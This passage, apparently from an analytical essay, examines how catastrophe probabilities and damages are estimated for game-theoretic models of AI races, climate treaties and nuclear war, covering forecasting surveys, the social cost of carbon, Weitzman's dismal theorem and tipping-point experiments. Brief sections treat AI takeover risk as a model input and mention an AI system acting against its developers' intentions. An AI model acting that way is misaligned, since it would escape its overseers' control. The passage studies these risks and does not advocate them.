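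The historical record cannot settle their dispute either. The experts' 8 per cent is about 0.11 per cent a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100, and the superforecasters' 4 per cent is about 0.05 per cent. A 77-year period without such a catastrophe would have a 92 per cent chance at the first rate and a 96 per cent chance at the second, so observing one would barely favour either forecast. Superforecasters built their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to forecasts for 2100.

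The newest estimates for AI come from a panel that the same organisers questioned in May and June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave AI a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe of this size by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and leaves AI a capable assistant. The estimate rose to 10 per cent if progress is rapid and produces AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The superforecasters on this panel were sometimes more worried than the experts. They saw a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with the experts' 62 per cent.

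Combining the 2 and the 10 per cent into one number would require a probability for each pace of progress. In an earlier round, the institute asked panellists to predict what share of their fellow panellists would later say that the rapid scenario best matched reality. The result, 23 per cent, was not a direct estimate of that scenario's probability, though it seemed to be one. The institute reworded the result after a reader of the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, objected.

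Forecasts outside the panel vary about as much. In March 2026, users of the platform Metaculus put the probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord's figure is one in six, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites both.

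### From a survey answer to a number in a model

Roussel and colleagues explain the 15 per cent risk in their model in a footnote. They cite a median of around 5 per cent for total extinction and argue that other catastrophes, such as permanent loss of control, are significantly more likely. As evidence, they note that 38 to 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and that an older survey found a 31 per cent risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. They call 15 per cent an "evidence-based estimate of the tail risk", but acknowledge that the surveys involve considerable uncertainty.

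The 15 per cent does not follow from these figures. The 38 to 51 per cent is a share of respondents, not the probability of an outcome. The 31 per cent includes outcomes that are bad but not catastrophic. The question behind the 5 per cent already covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so it gives no reason to expect a higher figure for permanent loss of control. The 15 per cent is close to that question's mean of 16.2 per cent, which would have been a simpler justification.

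The model needs the probability of catastrophe if a state races and wins. Even that mean would not provide it, because researchers gave a probability for AI in general, allowing for whatever safeguards and agreements they expected. Aarne and Petrie noticed this problem when they used the same survey to justify a risk of at least 10 per cent. They started from the 5 per cent median and reasoned that the risk without international coordination must be higher than the overall risk. They also thought that respondents had probably left out disasters short of extinction, such as a great-power war set off by AI competition. Both reasons for raising the estimate are sensible, but doubling the median is a guess.

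Their second reason was that states would consider a treaty only if they already thought the risk was substantial. This justifies assuming a high *perceived* risk when studying whether a treaty would last, but it isn't evidence that the actual risk is high.

The 75 per cent that appears in recent work on slowing AI development comes from a hypothetical example, not a survey. The example is in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. One proposal is for outside assessors to estimate each AI company's monthly risk, which the government would then cap. In the example, assessors expect 18 months of full-speed development between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put the risk of an irreversible AI takeover in that period at 75 per cent, and at about 40 per cent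 with the cap in place. With three companies, the lower figure allows each a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. The AI Futures Project described itself as highly uncertain and gave the numbers "for the sake of example".

By November the example had become the benchmark in an economic model. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) set the danger so that full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk, and the abstract compares the results of a safety policy with that figure. Gan says that these are judgments, not estimates, and reruns the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 per cent. Someone who reads only the abstract could still mistake 75 per cent for a forecast.

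### Which catastrophe the number refers to

"Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, depending on the speaker. In the nuclear forecasts above, the experts' probability of extinction is about one-fifteenth of their probability that a tenth of humanity dies.

The probability of an outcome must be multiplied by the loss from that same outcome. Suppose racing adds 15 percentage points to the probability of a very bad outcome, with 10 points for a setback, a loss of 2, and 5 for extinction, which this player counts as a loss of 50. The expected cost, *c* in the RAND model, is 0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 50 = 2.7. An analyst who treated all 15 points as extinction would get 7.5, and one who treated them all as a setback would get 0.3. With the cutoff of 1.2 from the earlier example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 0.3 and a stag hunt when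 it is 2.7 or 7.5. The confidence a country needs in its rival's restraint is 44 per cent when *c* is 2.7 and 16 per cent when it is 7.5.

Loss of control is especially hard to define because it may happen gradually. The AI Futures Project contrasts late signs of a takeover, such as a billion deaths, with early ones, such as a chief executive who can no longer turn off the company's data centre. By the time the late signs appear, governments may have lost the power to respond. The early signs are vaguer and may be harder to agree on.

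### A probability for each combination of choices

A player deciding whether to race needs to know how much its choice changes the risk of catastrophe. Suppose one researcher believes that a race would carry a 10 per cent risk and mutual restraint none, and considers the two equally likely. This researcher would put the overall probability at 5 per cent, and so would a colleague who thinks the risk is 5 per cent whatever anyone does. The survey's median is compatible with both views, but they have different implications for the game. Racing adds 10 percentage points of risk on the first view and nothing on the second, in which case *c* is 0 and fear of catastrophe gives nobody a reason to hold back.

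A modeller therefore needs a function that gives a probability of catastrophe for every combination of choices. The 2026 panel's estimates roughly supply two values, 2 per cent for slow progress and 10 per cent for rapid progress. The AI Futures Project's example supplies two more, 40 per cent without racing and 75 per cent with it. If the panel's rapid progress is treated as racing, then racing adds 8 percentage points in the first case and 35 in the second. However, the panel's figures describe worlds in which progress *turns out* slow or rapid. If progress is rapid because the technology proves easy, a government that chooses restraint will not get the full 8-point reduction.

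The modeller must also decide what happens when one player is reckless and the other careful. The following table shows three ways to apply a 15 per cent risk to two equally capable states, counting only the risk that racing adds:

| | One state races | Both race | Reduction from pausing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the winner's care matters** | 12% | 15% | 3 points |
| **Any reckless state creates the full danger** | 15% | 15% | None |
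| **Each reckless state adds a separate danger** | 15% | 28% | 13 points |

The top row follows Roussel and colleagues' model with σ = 0.1, and the middle row follows the RAND model. Separate dangers would fit a world in which the loser of the race still builds its own system, a possibility that Roussel and colleagues leave for future work.

Anyone building a model that includes time must also choose between risk per step of progress and risk per month of exposure. Gan takes this distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Step risk comes from training a stronger system with unknown properties, so it depends on how far the technology advances. State risk comes from operating a system of a given strength, since each month gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions.

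Gan measures both with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard over the whole period adds up to H, the probability of catastrophe is

**P = 1 − e⁻ᴴ**

A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an H of 1.39. Now suppose that developers take 36 months instead of 18 to cover the same ground, and that nobody uses the extra time to make AI safer. The state risk doubles, since the developers spend twice as long at every level, while the step risk stays the same:

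| Source of the risk | 18 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps only** | 75% | 75% |
| **Half steps, half months of exposure** | 75% | 88% |
| **Months of exposure only** | 75% | 94% |

In all of these cases, delay reduces the risk only if people use the time well, and delay alone increases it if exposure matters. In the middle row, safety research that cut every later hazard to a quarter of its value from the start would lower the risk from 88 per cent to 41. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces these hazards, so a game in which restraint simply means lower risk relies on an untested assumption about that effect.

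### Whether to use such estimates at all

Grace and colleagues admit that their respondents are probably not accurate forecasters, but argue that everyone must rely on educated guesses, and that people who know the technology are among those best placed to make them. In other settings, the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. A government that races to gain an advantage without estimating the risk is still acting as if the risk were below some cutoff, whereas stating a probability at least lets others challenge it.

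Rough estimates are sometimes enough. If a player thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad as victory is good, the LessWrong post's cutoff is a 1 per cent probability of catastrophe. The survey medians, the 2026 panel's two figures and the numbers in the race models are all above that, so an analyst would not have to choose between 5 and 15 per cent. However, some of these figures describe different events, and a player who shares LeCun's view would still put the probability below the cutoff.

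If catastrophe is only nine times as bad, the cutoff is 10 per cent, and the game depends on which average is used: the survey's median of 5 per cent gives a prisoner's dilemma, while its mean of 16.2 per cent gives a stag hunt. The mean suits someone who wants to give every respondent's view equal weight, because it counts a few very high answers in full. The median better describes a typical researcher. Field found that experts divide into one camp that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. If that is right, neither average describes the disagreement well, and a player in either camp will not act on the average of the two.

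This is a good reason to run a model with several probabilities of catastrophe. But varying the probability does not help if the model is wrong about how each side's choices affect the danger. Surveys could provide better evidence on this by asking researchers for separate probabilities of catastrophe if both sides race, if only one does, and if neither does.

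## Estimating the damage when extreme outcomes dominate

Climate change best shows how analysts estimate the size of a loss, as opposed to its probability, because scientists have measured greenhouse gases, temperatures and some of the resulting harm for decades.

### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a sum of money

Economists summarise the harm in a figure called the social cost of carbon. This is the present value of all the future harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide:

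**SCC = Σₜ D(t) × [harm in year t with the extra tonne − harm in year t without it]**

As in the payoff formula, D(t) is the weight given to year *t*. Economists estimate the harm with integrated assessment models, which join simple models of the climate and the economy. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) updates DICE, the most widely used of these models. A newer model, GIVE, released in 2022, makes the calculation in four steps.

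The first step is to project population, income and emissions to 2300. GIVE's projections combine past trends with expert judgment, and they vary widely. The median for net emissions in 2100 is 17 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the 90 per cent range runs from −7 to 62 billion.

The second step goes from emissions to warming. The evidence on carbon dioxide concentrations is excellent. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show that they stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years (Weitzman 2009, *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*), and they have since passed 420. The temperature response is less certain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021 that a lasting doubling of carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2 and 5°C of warming.

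In the third step, a damage function estimates the harm from warming. GIVE has separate functions for agriculture, energy use, sea-level rise, and deaths from heat and cold. Researchers base such functions on how death rates, crop yields and energy bills have varied with temperature in the past, so the evidence comes mostly from small temperature changes.

The last step converts the harm into money and discounts it. Economists price deaths with the "value of a statistical life", which they infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If people would pay $1,000 each to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million.

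GIVE's developers ran the model 10,000 times, varying the uncertain quantities. With a near-term discount rate of 2 per cent, they obtained these costs per tonne in 2020 dollars:

| | Mean | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| **Deaths from heat and cold** | $90 | $39 to $165 |
| **Agriculture** | $84 | −$23 to $263 |
| **Energy use** | $9 | $4 to $15 |
| **Sea-level rise** | $2 | $0 to $4 |
| **Total** | $185 | $44 to $413 |

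The range for agriculture includes negative costs because extra carbon dioxide and warmth might help some crops. The estimated cost of sea-level rise is low partly because the seas rise slowly and partly because the model assumes that coastal regions adapt in the best possible way.

The range for the total is wide enough to change the game that countries are playing. Suppose two blocs of countries each decide whether to cut one tonne of emissions at a cost of $100, and each bears half of the global harm. Their payoffs in dollars depend on the social cost of carbon:

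| | SCC = $44 | SCC = $185 | SCC = $413 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cut** | −56 | 85 | 313 |
| **Cutting alone** | −78 | −7.5 | 106.5 |
| **Only the other cuts** | 22 | 92.5 | 206.5 |
| **Neither cuts** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $44, the blocs are better off if neither cuts. At $185 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at $413 each bloc cuts whatever the other does. With more countries, each bears a smaller share of the harm, so a wider range of estimates produces a prisoner's dilemma.

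### What the estimates include

GIVE leaves out lost labour productivity, conflict, migration, damage to biodiversity and most tipping points. Its developers expected that adding these would probably raise the total. *Accounting for ocean impacts nearly doubles the social cost of carbon* (Bastien-Olvera, Aburto-Oropeza and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm to corals, mangroves, seaports, fisheries and fish farming at $48 a tonne, with the middle half of its results between $38 and $70. Including this harm nearly doubled the social cost of carbon in the model the paper used.

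However, adding the ocean estimate of $48 to GIVE's $185 would be a mistake, because the ocean estimate uses a higher discount rate. At 2 per cent it rises to $168, but adding that figure would still combine two models with different assumptions and could count some coastal damage twice.

A more complete estimate of climate damage can be lower than the one it replaces. Nordqvist (2026), in *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon*, reports on research by Frances Moore of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues. They put the cost of heat's effect on labour productivity at $41 a tonne, with a 90 per cent range of $1 to $108. They also updated the evidence on crops, which cut estimated agricultural damage from $95 to $29 a tonne, so the total for 2025 emissions fell from $204 to $179.

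In an earlier paper, *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (2024), Moore, Drupp and colleagues tried to correct for omissions across the whole literature. They collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. The mean was $132 and the median only $39, because a few estimates were very large. They then surveyed the researchers behind these studies, most of whom thought the published figures too low. Common reasons were that most models ignore lasting damage to economic growth, tipping points, and the difficulty of replacing natural goods with manufactured ones.

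Moore and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the published estimates and used it to predict the results of models with the features and discount rates that experts preferred. The mean was $283, about twice the surveyed authors' average best estimate of $142, with a 5 to 95 per cent range of $32 to $874. A second method, based on regression, produced a mean of $633. The reweighting supports a higher figure than the published average, but how much higher depends on the method.

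Tol, an economist who has collected such estimates for two decades, has a larger set. His *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)* contains 14,884 estimates from 528 papers. His mean is $411 per tonne of carbon in 2024 dollars, or about $112 per tonne of carbon dioxide, since a tonne of carbon produces 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The most common values are far lower, between about $14 and $20.

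Tol's mean also depends on how he treats extreme estimates. He gives less weight to those above about $435 per tonne of carbon dioxide and none to those above about $3,150, which he regards as more than people could pay. Moore and colleagues drop the highest and lowest 0.1 per cent of estimates. They found that the published estimates have a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean but infinite variance, so a few new papers could still shift the average.

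Tol (2025), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, found that publication and citation bias may have inflated published figures. This is compatible with the experts' complaint, because journals might prefer striking results even if most models omit real damage. The average published figure is therefore a poor guide, since it could be too high or too low.

### Estimates based on economic growth

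Some economists compare temperatures with national output instead of adding up kinds of harm. This captures effects that nobody has listed, as long as they reduce output. The estimate also depends on how long the damage lasts. If a hot year costs a country 1 per cent of its output and the economy then recovers, the loss is modest. If warming lowers growth by 0.1 percentage points every year for 75 years, output ends up 7 per cent lower than it would have been.

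Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, compared output with global temperature, which is more closely related to extreme weather than a single country's temperature is. They found that 1°C of warming lowers world GDP by more than 20 per cent in the long run. Their estimate of the social cost of carbon exceeds $1,200 a tonne, according to Altiorem's *The macroeconomic impact of climate change*. In an earlier version, the estimate was above $1,000 with global temperature, about seven times the $151 they got with local temperature, as Energy Monitor reported. The case for using global temperature is plausible, but there is only one global temperature series, so the estimate rests on far fewer independent observations than a comparison of many countries would.

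*Nature* retracted another very high estimate. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in the journal that projected a 19 per cent loss of world income within 26 years. With high emissions, it projected a 62 per cent loss by 2100, about three times earlier estimates. Critics found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. Without that country, the projected loss in 2100 fell to 23 per cent, according to Slashdot's *Top Journal Retracts Study Predicting Catastrophic Climate Toll*.

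Uzbekistan produces about 0.1% of the world's output. Its data could change the global result so much because Kotz and his co-authors estimated the relation between climate and growth from all regions together, then applied it everywhere. An error in one country's records therefore affected the forecasts for every other country.

A second criticism was that the study understated its uncertainty. Neighbouring regions tend to boom and slump together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent regions would. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, argued that the study had overlooked much of this correlation, and that its results were not statistically significant once this was properly corrected. Kotz and his co-authors revised their estimate from 19 per cent to 17 and widened its uncertainty range. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignored correlations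 between distant regions with linked economies.

*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the study in December 2025. They planned to submit a new version for peer review, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). The retraction does not show that damage will be small, since a 23 per cent loss would still be enormous. The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) recommends that banks and governments use many projections rather than one study. This protects them from a single faulty dataset, but they would still be misled if all the projections left out the same thing.

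Most projections of climate damage add the average yearly warming to every day of the year, although some seasons warm more than others. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, November 2026) estimates that accounting for these seasonal differences increases the damage to growth in the middle of the century by about 16 per cent.

### Damage functions beyond the range of experience

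Better data can improve estimates for the next degree or two of warming. For much larger changes, the result depends mainly on the shape of the damage function. In DICE and similar models, the share of output that remains after *T* degrees of warming has the form

**1 / (1 + aTᵏ)**

where *a* sets the size of the damage and *k* how quickly it grows. The usual choice is *k* = 2. The following table uses three values of *k*, with *a* chosen so that 2°C of warming always costs 2 per cent of output:

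| Warming | Loss if k = 2 | Loss if k = 3 | Loss if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1°C** | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| **2°C** | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| **4°C** | 8% | 14% | 25% |
| **6°C** | 16% | 36% | 62% |
| **10°C** | 34% | 72% | 93% |

At 1°C the three functions differ by less than half a percentage point, which would be very hard to detect in economic data. At 6°C the highest loss is four times the lowest. In his reply to Nordhaus, Weitzman wrote that economists had adopted the quadratic form because it was familiar and convenient. He accepted it for small temperature changes but thought it highly questionable for catastrophic ones.

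The formula, which treats damage as a percentage of output, also implies that people can make up for a hotter world with more goods. Nordhaus had argued that a richer future society would have more output to offset serious warming. Weitzman replied that this conclusion results partly from the formula. If the harm from warming is instead subtracted from the benefit of consumption, wealth compensates for it less well, and much deeper emissions cuts become worthwhile even without any uncertainty.

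The amount of warming has a long upper tail too. In a simple model, doubling carbon dioxide causes 1.2 / (1 − *g*) degrees of warming, where *g* is the strength of the feedbacks that amplify it. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) uses an estimate that thawing soils and similar sources of greenhouse gas would add 0.067 to *g*. That raises 3°C of warming to 3.6°C, but 10°C to 22.6°C.

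Before this addition, Weitzman inferred from 22 studies of climate sensitivity a 5 per cent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 10°C. With it, his rounded estimates were a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain". They now look too high given the Intergovernmental Panel's narrower 2021 range, because the same addition raises the top of that range from 5°C to about 7°C. The mechanism still applies, because a small error in *g* matters more the closer *g* is to 1.

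### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's general argument starts from how little we can learn from experience about extreme outcomes. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution with a known average. If an analyst also knows the standard deviation, the chance of a fall of at least six standard deviations is about one in a billion. If the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from ten observations, the chance rises to about one in 15,000, because the true value may be larger than the estimate. More observations reduce the difference, but the tail remains heavy however many there are.

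The argument also needs an assumption about utility, the value that people get from consumption. Economists usually assume that losing a further dollar hurts more when people are already poor. A common formula, which Nordhaus's model also used, is

**U = −1 / C**

where C is consumption as a share of its normal level. Normal consumption gives a utility of −1. A 90 per cent loss gives −10, a 99 per cent loss −100 and a 99.9 per cent loss −1,000. As consumption approaches zero, utility falls without limit.

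Now let P(n) be the probability that consumption falls to 10⁻ⁿ of its normal level, so that *n* = 1 is a 90 per cent loss, *n* = 2 a 99 per cent loss, and so on. The expected loss of utility is

**Σₙ P(n) × (10ⁿ − 1)**

This sum is finite only if the probabilities shrink quickly enough to offset losses that grow about tenfold at each step. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of losing at least 90 per cent of consumption. The chance of losing at least 99 per cent is one-eighth of that, the chance of losing at least 99.9 per cent is one twenty-seventh, and the chance at the nth step is 1/n³ of the first. The probabilities approach zero, but the terms of the sum eventually grow almost tenfold at each step, so the expected loss is infinite.

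Weitzman's own result, the dismal theorem, is that with a heavy tail, one extra unit of future consumption has infinite expected value for a broad class of utility functions. Society should then be willing to give up almost everything today to secure that unit, and cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

One way to restore a finite answer is to cap the worst possible loss. The table shows, for different caps, the certain loss of consumption that would be as bad as the gamble just described. Each calculation counts any loss above the cap as equal to the cap. The second row uses a lighter tail, in which each further step is one-hundredth as likely as the step before. The third row keeps the heavy tail but uses logarithmic utility, which falls more slowly as people become poor.

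| Worst possible loss | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heavy tail, U = −1/C** | 8.3% | 16.8% | 34.9% | 66.0% |
| **Lighter tail, U = −1/C** | 8.3% | 9.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| **Heavy tail, U = log C** | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

In the first row, raising the cap from 99 to 99.9 per cent doubles the estimate, although the outcomes affected have a total probability of only 1 in 2,700. In the other two rows, raising the cap beyond 99 per cent hardly changes the estimate.

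The cap also affects the AI race. With U = −1/C, even unlimited wealth would raise utility only from −1 to 0, so victory is worth at most 1. In the LessWrong post's model, the cutoff for the probability of catastrophe is then at most 10 per cent if a catastrophe destroys 90 per cent of consumption, and at most 1 per cent if it destroys 99 per cent. A state that puts the risk at 5 per cent could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma in the first case, but is in a stag hunt in the second.

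### Objections to the theorem

Nordhaus (2010) argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. The table supports this for total utility, since the expected loss stays finite with either a lighter tail or logarithmic utility. He also objected to using a utility function that produces such extreme results near zero consumption. Taken literally, such a function would justify unlimited spending to remove a tiny chance of ruin from any cause, including an asteroid.

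Weitzman answered that Nordhaus used the same family of utility functions in all his own models. If the function is unreliable for catastrophes, so are the moderate policies that Nordhaus derived from it. This is a fair point about Nordhaus's models, but it doesn't show that the function is right.

They also disagreed about how to combine the 22 studies of climate sensitivity. Weitzman treated them as separate models, each of which might be correct, and averaged their distributions. Nordhaus treated them more like repeated measurements of one quantity, which makes the combined estimate more precise. Weitzman accepted that Nordhaus's method might cut a 5 per cent chance of extreme warming to 2 per cent, but said he would still find that disturbing.

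Weitzman (2011) restated the theory for a symposium. Another participant, the economist Robert Pindyck, thought it made little sense for an extra unit of consumption to become infinitely valuable. If its value has an upper limit, its expected value is finite even with a heavy tail. Depending on the limit, a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending on emissions cuts than a heavy-tailed one, because it may make moderately bad outcomes more likely.

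Weitzman had already proposed his own limit in the 2009 paper. It resembles the value of a statistical life, but measures how much consumption society would give up to reduce the risk of losing civilisation. He presumed this value was very large. Analysts can observe the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, but they have no market data for this value because nobody has bought or sold a reduction in the risk of human extinction on behalf of everyone.

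The critics are right that the infinite expected loss comes from the mathematics and should not guide policy. But Weitzman's practical point still holds. When the tail is heavy and aversion to loss is strong, the recommended policy depends on a cap on losses that cannot be estimated from the data. An analyst who reports results for only one cap hides the most important choice in the calculation.

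### The physical effects of nuclear war

Estimates of the harm from nuclear war depend on a similar chain of steps. Weapons set cities on fire, the fires produce soot, and some of it rises into the stratosphere. There it blocks sunlight for years and cools the surface, so harvests fail and people starve. Researchers have evidence on parts of this chain from the firestorms of the Second World War, large wildfires and volcanic eruptions, but nobody has observed the whole sequence.

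Lili Xia, Alan Robock and their colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than two billion people could die, mostly from famine, after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. But modellers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a regional exchange of a hundred nuclear weapons in 2018 and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause lasting global cooling.

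The disagreement is largely about how much a modern city would burn and how high its smoke would climb. Better crop models cannot settle it, because an error in the amount of soot carries through every later step. The number of deaths also depends on whether countries keep trading food, and on how much animal feed they divert to people. Governments would make these choices after the war, so they are harder to predict than the physics.

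Economists can check a climate damage function against small changes in temperature. They have no comparable small change for nuclear war, because a limited exchange might escalate to a full one, and a slightly hotter fire might lift far more soot into the stratosphere. The largest simulated losses also fall in the range where the choice of utility function and cap matters most.

The climatic effects matter for the game because they are a shared harm, like *c* in the RAND model. A state that destroyed all of its rival's weapons in a surprise attack might escape serious harm if there were no severe cooling. But if the fires cooled the climate enough to cause a famine at home, the attack could be a disaster for that state even without retaliation. How strongly this deters a first strike depends on which estimate the state's leaders believe.

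## How uncertainty about a tipping point affects cooperation

Uncertainty about how much warming would trigger a climate catastrophe can harm cooperation more than uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be. Countries may agree on the severity without knowing the threshold. In 2009 the Copenhagen Accord named 2°C as the limit for dangerous warming, and a year later negotiators were discussing 1.5°C.

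### Known and uncertain tipping points

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) uses a game-theoretic model to explain how uncertainty about a tipping point affects cooperation. A smaller example shows the reasoning. Two countries can each cut one unit of emissions at a cost of 5, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 12. In one version, they know that avoiding the catastrophe takes two units of cuts. In the other, it takes one, two or three units with equal probability, so the average is still two.

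| | Two units needed | One, two or three units needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cut** | −5 | −9 |
| **Cutting alone** | −17 | −13 |
| **Only the other cuts** | −12 | −8 |
| **Neither cuts** | −12 | −12 |

When the countries know the tipping point, a country that abandons a joint effort to cut emissions saves 5 but loses 12 in the catastrophe that follows. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to cut. It is also an equilibrium for neither to cut, so the game is a stag hunt. When the countries don't know the tipping point, each unit cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by a third, which is worth 4 to each country. Cutting a unit costs 5, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by not cutting although both would be better off if both cut.

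Suppose instead that the size of the loss is uncertain and equally likely to be 6 or 18. The average is still 12, so every number in the table stays the same for countries that judge a risk by its average loss. But if the average rose above 15, each country would cut whatever the other did, even with an uncertain tipping point.

Barrett's model has any number of identical countries, and each chooses how far to cut. Further cuts become steadily more expensive, but every unit also reduces gradual warming, which benefits all countries. If *q* is a country's own cut and Q is the total, its payoff is

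**bQ − cq²/2 − X (if Q falls short of the tipping point)**

where *b* is the benefit per unit from less gradual warming, *c* sets the cost of cutting and X is the loss from catastrophe. In Barrett's example there are 20 countries, *b* and *c* are 1, and avoiding catastrophe takes 600 units, or 30 from each country. A country that drops out would cut only 1 unit, which saves it 449.5 in costs and loses it 29 in benefits from less gradual warming. It gains 420.5 on balance, so it stays in only if X is at least that large. The countries as a group would want to avoid catastrophe whenever X is at least 50. Between the two cutoffs they face a prisoner's dilemma.

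Now suppose that the tipping point could lie anywhere between 590 and 610 units. To rule out catastrophe, each country has to cut 30.5 units. Withholding a little of that saves 29.5 per unit on balance and raises the chance of catastrophe by one-twentieth per unit, so X must be at least 20 × 29.5, or 590, to keep a country from doing so. A wider range raises this cutoff much further:

| Smallest loss at which it pays to rule out catastrophe | 600 units | 590 to 610 | 550 to 650 |
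|---|---|---|---|
| **For all countries acting together** | 50 | 55 | 78 |
| **For each country acting alone, if the others do their share** | 421 | 590 | 3,150 |

Barrett's own table has 8,703 and 9,923 in place of 590 and 3,150. Those figures are too high for his payoff function, because a country facing a loss of 600 and a range of 590 to 610 would already gain nothing by cutting less than its share. His conclusion still holds after the correction, since the gap between the two rows still grows quickly as the range widens, but a narrow range damages cooperation much less than it would if his figures were right. He also found that heavy tails in the distribution of the tipping point make little difference, though he assumed that countries value losses in proportion to their size.

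When the tipping point is known and the loss is large, a treaty only has to help countries settle on the better of two equilibria. Once there, no country gains by leaving. Even then, countries may need to communicate. Barrett discusses an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups of six knew exactly how much they had to contribute but could not communicate. Only five of the ten groups contributed enough.

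### The experiments of Barrett and Dannenberg

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for emissions cuts, and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. They could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost about €15.

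Before contributing, all the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. They then made their contributions at the same time, and only once. If the tipping point or the loss was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel chose its value at the end, with every value in the range equally likely. Ten groups played each of four versions:

| Uncertain quantity | Chips needed | Loss per player | Mean group contribution | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
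|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| **Size of the loss** | 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| **Tipping point** | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| **Both** | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

If a group needs 150 chips to avoid catastrophe and has exactly that many, a player who withholds an expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15.05. If the tipping point could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, withholding a chip within that range raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The player still saves €1 but loses only an expected €0.20, which is €0.15 from the added risk and the €0.05 that every contributed chip pays, so withholding the chip is worthwhile. Yet each player would earn €30 if the group contributed all its chips, compared with €16 if nobody contributed.

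Of the 20 groups with an uncertain tipping point, 16 contributed so little that catastrophe was certain, and the other four lowered its chance only to between 80 and 93 per cent. Players were not quite as selfish as the theory predicts, since about two-thirds contributed something, often just their ten cheap chips. When players knew the tipping point, 98 per cent contributed at least as much as they had pledged. In each of the two groups that still failed, one player contributed far less than promised.

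These results are strong evidence that an uncertain tipping point can destroy cooperation, but weaker evidence that uncertainty about the loss is harmless. With a known tipping point of 150 chips, a player who contributes nothing instead of 15 chips gains €5.25 before any catastrophe, so the game is a stag hunt whenever the loss exceeds €5.25. The possible losses ranged from €10 to €20, all above that cutoff, so the players had no reason to doubt that they were in a stag hunt. Published estimates of climate damage differ by far more than a factor of two. If some countries put the loss below the cutoff and others above it, uncertainty about the loss could also prevent cooperation.

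### How much uncertainty is too much

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how wide the range could be before cooperation should fail. Withholding an expensive chip saves €0.95 after subtracting the lost €0.05. If the range is *w* chips wide, it also raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if

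**w ≤ 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8**

They compared the known tipping point and the range of 100 to 200 from their earlier experiment with three new ranges, each played by ten new groups:

| Chips needed | Width of range | Mean group contribution | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who contributed at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | 0 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| **145 to 155** | 10 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
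| **140 to 160** | 20 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| **135 to 165** | 30 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
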